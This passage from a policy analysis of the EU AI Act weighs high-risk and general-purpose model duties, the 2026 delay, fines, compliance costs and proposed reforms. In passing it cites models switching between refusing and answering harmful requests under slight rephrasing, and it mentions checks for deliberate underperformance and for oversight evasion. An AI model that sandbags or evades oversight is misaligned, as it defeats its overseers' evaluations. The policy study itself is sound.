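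The wording of Article 9 supports this reading only in part. It limits the duty to risks that a provider can "reasonably" mitigate and calls for an "appropriate balance" between measures. But it also requires the provider to eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible", and the custom model is feasible. Taken literally, that phrase makes cost irrelevant, which would be hard to reconcile with proportionality. ALARP is the more workable interpretation, although no court has confirmed it.

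Discrimination limits how far ALARP can be applied. Many of the people with career breaks are mothers, so a 3% error rate for this group might amount to sex discrimination. Equality law does not excuse discrimination just because removing it would be expensive, and Teichmann also thinks that systematic discrimination would probably be unacceptable as a residual risk.

Article 55 requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to assess and mitigate risks but, unlike Article 9, does not require the remaining risk to be acceptable. That condition comes from the Code, in which Samwald and colleagues let each signatory write its own criteria. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* points out that companies must at least define their risk tiers in advance, instead of deciding around the time of release. Companies judge their own risks under both sets of rules, but the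 law requires the maker of the hiring tool to set thresholds before testing and does not require this of a model provider that stays outside the Code.

ALARP would also be harder to apply to a systemic-risk model. It works in the hiring example because the tool processes thousands of people, so someone can count its mistakes and estimate what each improvement would achieve. Nobody can count how many biological attacks a safeguard has prevented. Without even a rough probability of an attack, a company can argue that almost any expensive measure is grossly disproportionate, and a regulator can argue the opposite.

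### Should the law set a number?

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) argue that no major framework for regulating AI, including the AI Act, defines acceptable risk in measurable terms or gives a technical method for checking it. They contrast this with aviation, where a critical function such as flight control must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing per hour of operation.

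Under one proposal, a public authority would set the acceptable probability of failure and the range of conditions in which it applies. A statistical tool called RoMA, which needs no access to the system's internals, would then estimate how often the system fails when its inputs change slightly at random. On small neural networks, where an exact calculation was possible, RoMA's estimates were off by less than 1% and took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours.

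The best part of the proposal is that it separates setting a limit on errors from testing whether a system meets it. Deciding how many qualified applicants a hiring tool may wrongly reject is a political question, and the company that sells the tool is badly placed to answer it alone. Once the limit is set, checking that the tool stays within it is technical work that a tester can do.

The aviation figure is harder to apply. By the same arithmetic as for the 300-task benchmark, a tester would need about three billion trials without a failure to rule out a failure rate above one in a billion from trials alone. A limit of 1% for a hiring tool would take only about 300. Levy and Perl also designed their method for random errors, such as typing errors in a CV, and exclude deliberate attacks, such as attempts to get round a safety filter. They cite research in which small changes in phrasing made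 leading language models switch between refusing and answering harmful requests 5 to 20% of the time, which suggests how much an attacker could gain from rewording.

The criticism is therefore correct for both sets of rules, but the remedy suits only some high-risk systems. An authority could plausibly publish maximum error rates for hiring tools or medical software, but for a systemic-risk model it would do better to set limits for particular safeguards than to invent a probability of catastrophe.

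### What the 2026 amending regulation made lighter

The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most high-risk duties were due to apply. Parliament had adopted it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

The most important change in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) was to delay the duties for high-risk systems. Duties for the uses in Annex III moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. In the recitals, legislators explain that the technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up authorities and assessment bodies, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. Without the delay, companies would have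 had to guess what the standards would require, and possibly redo the work once the standards appeared.

That is a good reason to postpone requirements on accuracy or data quality, but the delay covers many other duties too. An employer doesn't need a technical standard to tell applicants that software is ranking them, or to assign a competent person to oversee it. Legislators could have let these duties start on time, because postponing them saves little money and leaves applicants less informed.

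The delay also extends past the new deadline for systems already on the market by then, which are exempt from the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the provider needs to have sold only one unit of the same type and model before the deadline to qualify. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed significantly.

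Some other changes reduce protection little or not at all. Legislators narrowed the term "safety component" because companies could not tell what it covered. In a lift, software that controls the brakes counts as a safety component, but software that only shortens waiting times no longer does. A system whose failure would endanger health and safety counts whatever purpose its provider states.

Legislators also dealt with overlaps between the AI Act and older product laws. The Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where a sector's own rules make a requirement of the AI Act redundant. It may limit the requirement only if the other law protects people at least equally well and overall protection doesn't fall. This simplification rule in the Act is close to the "equally effective" condition of the proportionality test. Legislators moved machinery entirely to its own sector's law, and the Commission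 must add matching AI requirements there by August 2028.

### Relief for companies that have outgrown "small"

The regulation also gave relief to small mid-caps. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the limits as fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover up to €150 million or a balance sheet total up to €129 million. According to the recitals, these companies have much the same trouble with paperwork as smaller ones, and they shouldn't suddenly face the rules for large enterprises because they have grown.

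Small mid-caps, like small and medium-sized companies, can now use a simplified form for technical documentation, and authorities consider a company's size when they assess its quality management. The Act still requires the same "degree of rigour" and level of protection. A more generous simplification of quality management, previously limited to microenterprises, now covers small and medium-sized companies without partner or linked enterprises, but not small mid-caps. In *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), ACT, a trade association that had called the high-risk duties disproportionate for small companies, welcomes the changes and says they address several of its concerns.

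The largest difference from the model rules is in the fines. For small and medium-sized companies, Article 99(6) caps a fine at the percentage or the fixed amount, whichever is lower. The start-up with a turnover of €20 million could therefore be fined at most €600,000 for breaking the high-risk rules. For breaking the model rules, it could be fined up to €15 million, 25 times as much, because Article 101 in the European Commission's edition has no lower cap for small companies. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €150 million can now be fined at most €4.5 million under the high-risk rules, but still up to €15 million under the model rules.

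Model providers have one apparent advantage, since Article 101 allows a fine only for intentional or negligent conduct. For high-risk systems, Article 99 mentions intent and negligence only among the factors that affect the amount of a fine. But in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), a data protection case, the Court of Justice interpreted a similar list as requiring fault, so courts may require it under Article 99 too.

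### What legislators kept

The Commission originally proposed dropping the duty to register systems that fall under Annex III but that their providers don't consider high-risk. Parliament and the Council kept the duty but shortened the registration form. Providers no longer have to list the member states where they sell the system or summarise why they think it isn't high-risk.

Losing the list of countries matters little. Losing the summary matters more, because it let journalists and researchers spot a weak excuse without asking anyone. Authorities keep the same access as before, since they can still request the full assessment, which the provider must write before it sells the system.

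The regulation also tightened the Act in a few places. It bans systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, and it allows suppliers of AI models to be fined if they don't cooperate properly with the companies that build high-risk systems on those models.

It also removed the Commission's power to approve a code of practice by implementing act, which the Commission could have used to make the Code binding on companies that haven't signed it, such as Meta. Legislators deleted the power on the grounds that codes have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity.

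### Why the model rules kept their date

Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows that the dates for models did not change. The recitals give no separate reason for keeping them. The Commission's proposal suggests one, noting that the model duties already applied and mentioning the Code, the guidelines and the templates as sources of clarity. The argument for the high-risk delay was that companies had nothing to follow, but model providers had these documents. Delaying the model duties would also have rewarded the companies that had prepared least.

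The model rules were not necessarily clearer than those for high-risk systems, since companies and regulators are still arguing about what counts as a serious incident and whether the Act covers testing before release. But waiting for harmonised standards would have postponed enforcement and might not have settled either question.

### The AI Office's powers over systems

The amending regulation makes the AI Office solely responsible for supervising a system if the company that built it, or another company in the same group, also built the general-purpose model inside it. Exceptions include systems for regulated products, critical infrastructure and courts. The AI Office also supervises AI that forms part of the largest online platforms and search engines.

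Its powers over these systems are broader than its powers over models. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. It can recover the cost of an investigation from a company that broke the rules, and it can fine a company for breaking a binding commitment. It can also impose periodic penalty payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover, which is about €5.5 million a day for a company with an annual turnover of €40 billion.

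If OpenAI sold a hiring tool built on its own model, the AI Office could inspect its European offices to investigate the tool but not the model. The Office may use anything it finds, including evidence about the model, for any purpose of the Act. OpenAI would have good grounds to object if the tool were only a pretext.

The AI Office has few chances to use these powers on high-risk systems, because the duties it would enforce don't apply yet. The regulation calls for the Office to have "adequate resources", subject to the budget procedure.

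### A hiring tool built on a systemic-risk model

Suppose a software company builds a tool that ranks job applicants, using a systemic-risk model from a much larger provider. A private employer buys the tool. The model falls under Article 55 and the tool under the high-risk rules.

| Who | What they must know or do | Enforceable from |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Assess systemic risks, and tell the toolmaker about the model's capabilities and limitations | 2 August 2026, or a year later for an older model |
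| Model provider and toolmaker | Agree in writing on information, technical access and other help | 2 December 2027 |
| Toolmaker | Test for bias and other risks, assess conformity, register the tool and monitor it after sale | 2 December 2027 |
| Employer | Oversee the tool, keep its logs, and inform applicants and staff | 2 December 2027 |

The model provider must test whether its model could help with a cyberattack, but it doesn't have to find out whether the model prefers applicants from certain universities unless it has identified discrimination as a systemic risk. The documents it gives the toolmaker must explain the model's limitations, but the Act doesn't expressly require them to include results for different groups of applicants. The written agreement is supposed to give the toolmaker whatever else it needs, such as access for its own tests. The amending regulation explicitly names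 AI models in the provision on this agreement, but that provision is in the delayed part of the Act.

Until December 2027, then, the model provider must hand over a general description, but nobody has a duty under the AI Act to check whether the tool treats applicants fairly. Equality and data protection law still apply, but applicants have to notice discrimination before they can challenge it, and the employer may not notice it either. If 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women pass the filter, the ten-point gap has a margin of error of about 12 points, so it could be due to chance. The delay suspends the duty of the toolmaker, which is best able to detect discrimination because it might have data on 5,000 men and 5,000 women across all its customers, giving a margin of error of less than two points.

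A toolmaker can start looking for bias before it is obliged to. The amending regulation already allows it to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, under strict safeguards where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias.

An applicant's right to an explanation is also in doubt. Article 86, which appears in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, lets people ask the employer what role a high-risk system played in a decision that seriously affects them. Legislators postponed the rule that defines which systems are high-risk but not Article 86 itself, so an employer could reasonably reply that its tool is not yet classified as high-risk.

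If the toolmaker launches in November 2027, the gap could last for years, because the private employer's tool would stay exempt until its design changed significantly. Replacing the underlying model would probably count as such a change, though the Act doesn't state this. The toolmaker would then have a reason to keep an old model with known flaws instead of switching to a better one.

An employer might also ask an ordinary chatbot to rank the applicants instead of using the tool. Once the high-risk rules apply, the employer would then become the provider of a high-risk system and take on all of a provider's duties. The chatbot's maker would have to help it meet them, unless the maker had clearly specified, for example in its terms of use, that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system. In that case, the employer could have duties it has no way of meeting.

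### What the model rules could borrow

Adding two of Article 9's requirements to Article 55 would improve it. Providers would have to ensure that the remaining risk is acceptable and set thresholds before testing. Signatories of the Code have already promised to do both, so the change would add almost no burden for them, but it would also apply to companies that refused to sign.

A check before sale would help if it worked as it does for hiring tools, whose providers complete an assessment and sign a declaration. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the Code already requires a full risk process before release. However, Article 55 sets no deadline for the provider's assessment. A legal requirement to finish it before release would close that gap and make somebody at the company personally answerable for the result.

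Certification by notified bodies would not work well for general-purpose models. Too few people can evaluate frontier models, and a company that releases a new model every few months could still be waiting for one model's certificate when it finishes the next. Certification would also have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during testing. The case for certification is strongest for models that anyone can download.

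Harmonised standards could help with measurement, for example by setting how many attempts testers should make and how they should report uncertainty. Experts are much less likely to agree on how much risk is acceptable. The delay to the high-risk duties shows the danger of making duties wait for standards, which gives everyone who benefits from a late standard a reason not to hurry. The EU avoided this for general-purpose models by using the Code in the meantime, and it should keep the Code in force until a standard is ready to replace it.

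The lower cap on fines would suit the documentation and copyright duties of Article 53, where a small provider's mistake is unlikely to endanger anyone. It would be too weak for the Article 55 duties on systemic-risk models, because a start-up can raise billions from investors and build such a model while earning little revenue. A fine capped at 3% of that revenue would not deter it.

The high-risk rules' exemption for products already on the market would be the worst feature to copy. A model that can help someone make a pathogen remains just as dangerous as it loses customers, whereas an old hiring tool harms fewer applicants as employers replace it.

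## Which changes would lower the burden without lowering protection?

Most proposals to lighten the model rules are based on cost, as was part of the case for delaying the high-risk rules. But no one appears to have published an estimate of what complying with the final Article 55, or the Safety and Security chapter, costs a provider.

### What the duties cost

The most often quoted compliance cost estimates are for AI systems. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites one estimate that compliance with the Act could make up as much as 17% of an AI system's cost, and another that it could cost up to €400,000 for some types of system. The 17% estimate dates from 2021, before the Act had a chapter on general-purpose models.

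The closest thing to an estimate of compliance costs for models is the *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) by The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit. It assesses the European Parliament's negotiating text, the strictest version then under discussion, using public data, interviews with experts at AI companies and evaluation organisations, and costs in other regulated industries such as medical devices.

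Its figures for a model at the threshold of 10^25 operations add up to just under €1 million: €483,000 for internal evaluations by five extra staff over four months, €138,000 for an external evaluation, and €360,000 for documentation and quality management.

| Training compute | Compliance cost | Investment in the model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | €0.8 million | €61 million | 1.34% |
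| 10^25 operations | €1.0 million | €234 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 operations | €1.4 million | €1,993 million | 0.07% |

The shares depend heavily on what counts as the cost of a model. The Future Society included the full price of buying the chips, which a company can use again for its next model. In 2024, the European Commission estimated that a training run at the threshold cost tens of millions of euros. If the run costs €50 million, €1 million for compliance adds 2%. *SB 53 FAQs*, a guide to California's 2025 law on frontier AI, estimates that a run at that law's threshold, which is ten times the EU's, costs in the high tens of millions of dollars. If cost rises in proportion to computing power, a run at the EU's threshold would cost less than $10 million, and compliance would add more than 10%. That overstates the share, because the price of a single run leaves out most of the cost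 of staff and failed experiments.

The Future Society's estimate of the compliance cost is probably too low, because it leaves out stronger safeguards, better security and any delay to a release. The Code also calls for more outside testing than The Future Society assumed. Thorough testing for the four named risks might take 240 person-days. At the highest salary in the analysis, that would cost about €460,000, more than three times the analysis's figure for external evaluation.

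The Future Society called its calculations "back-of-the-envelope" and used them to argue for stricter rules, though it made some cautious assumptions, such as San Francisco salaries. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US*, a post from the American think tank AEI, calls such estimates "notoriously unreliable". Its author asked chatbots to act as compliance officers, and two of them estimated that the first year's work under a Californian rule would take 400 to 580 hours, against an official estimate of 120. Chatbot estimates are weak evidence, but if The Future Society underestimated by the same factor, the cost at the threshold could be nearly €5 million, or 2% of its investment figure.

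Industry has offered little to replace these numbers. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm, argues that compliance costs are rising significantly for models that exceed the threshold but are much smaller than the best-known ones. No provider appears to have published its own costs. When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, it wrote that the law would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already follow. SB 53 requires less than the Code does, but under either one, a duty adds little cost if the company would have done the work anyway.

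Money is therefore unlikely to be the main burden for the largest providers. Delays, having to give access to sensitive parts of a model, and legal uncertainty may matter more, but nobody has measured these. The cost could be serious for a small company if the Commission designated its model despite it being below the threshold. If the model cost €2 million to train, a compliance bill of €0.8 million would add 40% to that cost.

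The AI Office could ask signatories to record the staff time and computing power that each evaluation takes. This would take them a few hours per model and make later arguments about proportionality much less speculative.

### Changes to testing

Mougan and colleagues propose wider use of tiered evaluations. This could pass the working test because it need not reduce knowledge of the risk or weaken mitigation. The Code requires a full assessment before release, but it could allow a provider to end that assessment early for any risk where its model clearly fails easy tasks. On the figures above, this would save about 60 person-days, or €116,000, for each such risk.

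To make sure that a failure is genuine, the rule should require a few hundred tasks, a check for deliberate underperformance, and the same skill in prompting as a full evaluation. The provider would then lose little knowledge. The savings would go mostly to companies some way behind the frontier.

Shared evaluation tools could help every provider. Samwald and colleagues already mention that sharing methods and infrastructure is efficient, but the chapter does not require providers to do so. If a good cyber evaluation cost €300,000 to design and €50,000 to run, ten providers would spend €3.5 million working separately, but only €800,000 if they shared one design.

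Providers that relied on a common benchmark would all miss the risks it failed to test. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) used language models to sort 194,955 questions from widely used benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies that matter under the Act. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, replicate itself or develop AI on its own. Newer tests may have filled some of these gaps, but a common benchmark would still tempt companies to train for it. Providers could avoid most of these problems by sharing the software that runs and grades the tests, letting an independent body keep the tasks secret, and continuing their own open-ended testing.

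Competition law might discourage AI companies from cooperating. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants an antitrust waiver so that companies can coordinate on safety, according to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Sharing test software is much less likely to need a waiver than agreeing on when to release models.

Cutting external evaluations, which CCIA Europe has criticised, would remove only about 14% of the compliance cost by The Future Society's estimate, or about 35% using the more realistic figure above. The evaluations are also intrusive. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists the access that signatories should give evaluators where adequate testing requires it, including access to a model's internal activations.

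Without outside evaluators, however, the AI Office would rely on tests by the company that wants to release the model. Yoshua Bengio, who helped write the safety chapter, insists that companies should not "grade their own homework", according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules. The Code already makes exceptions for a shortage of evaluators and for similarly safe models, so reducing the requirement further would mostly affect new or more dangerous models, for which outside evaluation is most useful.

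Providers might save less than they hope if the EU stops asking for outside evaluation, because they may still need it elsewhere. CSIS notes that Illinois kept compulsory outside evaluation, although legislators in California and New York dropped it after industry opposition. Amodei has called for third-party evaluators. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI. Providers would save more if several regulators accepted the same evaluation.

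### Changes to reports

The law firm Kennedys calls the rules for models "serious, burdensome and substantial" but thinks the Code can ease the burden by harmonising how companies comply. The Commission published a common template for serious incident reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. METR has put its example safety framework in the public domain, so a start-up can adapt it for free.

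Evaluation results would benefit most from a common format. *The EU's Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least Resistance* (Christoph, 2026) proposes a standard summary stating which version of the model was tested, what access evaluators had, how they drew out the model's abilities, which statistics they used, which dangers they covered and what the known limitations are. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then judge whether the evaluation was good enough without ordering another one. Without a common format, Christoph warns, a compliance team may end up preparing five different packages.

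The AI Office would gain too, because it could compare providers more easily, including on how well their safeguards withstand repeated attempts to bypass them. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) suggests a public taxonomy of the decisions behind a safety claim, such as what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. Providers would disclose these decisions to the AI Office but remain free to make them differently. This would add a page or two to a report.

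A template can encourage people to fill in boxes without thinking. Christoph replies that companies can report results in a common format and still choose how they test. That is right as long as the report leaves room for the company to explain its reasoning, because readers often learn more about a safety decision from that reasoning than from the figures.

Accepting documents written for other laws would also save some drafting. Anthropic publishes a Frontier Compliance Framework under SB 53 that describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks, much as the Code's framework does. It would make sense for the AI Office to accept such a document with an annex covering anything the Code requires that the document leaves out.

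American states have written clauses that offer a model for this, although they are meant for future federal rules rather than foreign ones. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* explains that a state agency identifies federal rules at least substantially equivalent to its own, and a developer may then declare that it will follow those instead. A developer that makes this declaration and then breaks the federal rules also breaks state law. California and New York allow this only for incident reports, while Illinois extends it to safety frameworks and independent audits.

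SB 53 as a whole would not pass such an equivalence test in Europe. CSIS finds that the EU covers more models, risks and kinds of harm than any state law. SB 53 leaves out large-scale manipulation and focuses on catastrophes that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It normally allows 15 days to report an incident, while the Code allows five for a serious cybersecurity breach. But SB 53 requires a report within 24 hours when someone faces an imminent threat of death, which is faster than the Code's ten days for a death.

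The AI Office should therefore accept individual documents prepared under the foreign law, but not treat compliance with that law as compliance with the Act. A provider could send it the 24-hour Californian report but could not wait 15 days to report the theft of a model. American legislators would shape only the first draft of what European officials read, because Article 55 would still apply and the provider would have to fill any gaps. The saving would be modest, since most of the cost is in doing the work rather than documenting it, but the AI Office would lose no information.

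### A pause or a higher threshold

In July 2025, a group of large European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, asked the Commission for a two-year pause of the Act that would cover the duties for general-purpose models as well as those for high-risk systems. Their best argument was about timing, because the Code appeared just over three weeks before the duties it explained took effect.

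As artificialintelligenceact.eu points out, companies already had a year's grace period before enforcement. A two-year pause would have delayed the duties until August 2027. If enforcement had still followed a year later, the Commission could not have compelled OpenAI to answer questions about the Hugging Face break-in until August 2028. Careless companies would have saved the most, since careful ones would have tested their models anyway.

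If guidance is late, the better remedy is to write it. In *À qui profite la simplification des règles ?*, the French AI safety organisation CeSIA makes this argument about the high-risk delay. It says the Commission could have issued temporary "common specifications" in place of the missing standards, and warns that the delay would encourage more requests to loosen the rules. In The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (October 2026), 59 leaders from business and science called the Digital Omnibus "a welcome start" and asked for "binding simplification" of the whole digital rulebook. They did not name a duty on models that they wanted to remove, so nobody can yet apply the working test to their request.

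A higher compute threshold, which France and Germany favoured, would give permanent relief. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI tracked three models above 10^26 operations and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The count is incomplete because companies often keep their computing power secret. Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 would release about five-sixths of the tracked models from the presumption of systemic risk. At The Future Society's estimate of €1 million per model, their providers would save about €15 million.

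Making exceptions easier to get for harmless models is a better way to lower the burden than raising the training-compute threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. With a higher threshold, the AI Office would lose its early warning about dangerous models just above the current one. Supporters of a higher threshold can fairly argue that 10^25 is no longer the frontier and that California and New York use 10^26. But those states also require annual revenue of at least $500 million, which would exempt a start-up that had raised billions but sold little.

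### Protecting signatories or binding everyone

Companies also worry that the Code will be used against them. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* suggested in early 2025 that a safe harbour could protect signatories from punitive enforcement if they make good-faith efforts to keep their commitments. It argued that companies will stop promising more than the minimum if extra promises carry the same penalties as legal duties. A safe harbour would reduce their need for legal advice and might persuade more of them to sign.

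A general safe harbour would also protect companies that were sincere but careless. The provider whose filter blocked 93% of harmful requests may honestly have believed that this was enough. The Act allows a fine for negligence, but a general safe harbour would in effect require bad faith. A company that never expects a fine has less reason to improve its filter before anyone complains, even if the Commission could still order it to do so, as supporters could point out.

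A narrower version could increase protection. The Commission could announce that it won't fine a signatory over a near miss, provided the company reported it promptly, fixed the cause and had not been reckless. Its leniency policy for cartels works similarly, sparing the first company that reports one from a fine. The AI Office would hear about faults that companies can now keep to themselves, and companies would face less legal risk for being open. Some might rely on reporting to escape fines, so the promise should not cover repeated failures of the same kind.

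Giving the Code general validity would raise the burden by imposing the Code's work on companies that had refused to sign it, such as Meta. Legislators would first have to restore the power to grant it, which they removed in July 2026. They should hesitate, because companies would fight harder over the next Code if it could bind them without their signature. Companies lobbied hard over the voluntary Code too, but a company that can decline to sign has less reason to block a strict text.

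Article 55 could require providers to set thresholds in advance and assess models before release, as the Code's signatories have promised to do. This would achieve most of the benefit more simply. Providers that have not signed the Code would face new costs, but they could still choose their own methods.

### Checking what companies declare

In November 2026, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain sent an open letter to the European Council, where the EU's heads of state and government meet. According to Uuk, they argue that systemic risk changed fundamentally in 2026, as new models acquired dangerous hacking abilities and AI systems attacked European IT systems. They want the EU to support a Technology Stability Board, an international body that Canada has proposed. Their most practical request is for independent checks of declared computing power and test results.

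Checking how much computing power a company used to train a model need not be expensive. If 5,000 chips can each perform 10^15 operations per second and run for 60 days at 40% of capacity, they perform about 10^25 operations. An auditor with the company's invoices and usage logs could tell within days whether its declared figure was plausible. The check would be harder if the company spread its training over several data centres or left out the computing power it used for synthetic data.

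An independent checker could verify reported test results by sampling them. Suppose a provider reports results for 500 cyber tasks and has misreported 10% of them. The Code's minimum is five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which would have about a 41% chance of including a misreported result. If the checker chose 50 at random instead, the chance would rise above 99%. The checker would read a tenth of the records and would not repeat any tests. This would catch false or careless reporting, but not a badly designed test.

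Companies could object that outsiders might leak secrets, so checkers could work on the provider's own machines. The AI Office already has the power to demand evidence, but random checks would reach companies that no incident had yet brought to its attention. These checks would add some burden, but much less than repeating the evaluations. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has gone further and proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier labs. Permanent teams might notice problems that random checks miss, but they would be far more intrusive, so their supporters should first show that random checks are not enough.

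This checking requires staff. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that the Commission faced criticism in the autumn over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. If a post costs €150,000 a year, the 38 new posts it has proposed would cost €5.7 million a year, roughly the cost of compliance for six models at the threshold, based on The Future Society's figures. Taxpayers would pay for the posts, and the main effect on providers would be the questions they received.

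More officials could ask better questions, decide more quickly whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk class, and spare companies months of uncertainty, though they could also ask more questions, which would raise the burden. Recruiting them is the harder problem. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that governing AI agents takes deep technical expertise that governments struggle to supply. The EU should still fund the posts, because almost every other reform here works better with a regulator that can understand the evidence.

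### Verdicts

Confidence is lowest where a reform depends on details that nobody has tried out.

| Change | Burden on providers | Knowledge and mitigation | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiered evaluations | Falls, mostly for weaker models | Little loss if failures are genuine | Adopt with conditions | Medium |
| Shared evaluation tools | Falls | Preserved if tasks stay secret and open-ended testing continues | Adopt | Medium |
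| Common report templates | Falls slightly | Knowledge rises | Adopt | High |
| Accepting SB 53 documents | Falls slightly | Preserved if providers fill the gaps | Adopt for individual documents | High |
| Two-year pause | Falls while it lasts | Both fall | Reject | High |
| Threshold of 10^26 | Falls sharply for most models in the class | Both fall | Reject; make exceptions easier | High |
| Fewer external evaluations | Falls | Knowledge falls | Reject beyond the existing exceptions | Medium to high |
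| General safe harbour | Legal risk falls | Mitigation falls | Reject | Medium |
| Safe harbour for near-miss reports | Legal risk falls | Knowledge probably rises | Try it | Low to medium |
| Independent checks | Rises slightly | Knowledge rises | Adopt, using random samples | Medium |
| More AI Office staff | Could rise or fall | Both probably rise | Adopt | High |
| General validity for the Code | Rises for non-signatories | Both rise at first, but the next Code may be weaker | Amend Article 55 instead | Low to medium |
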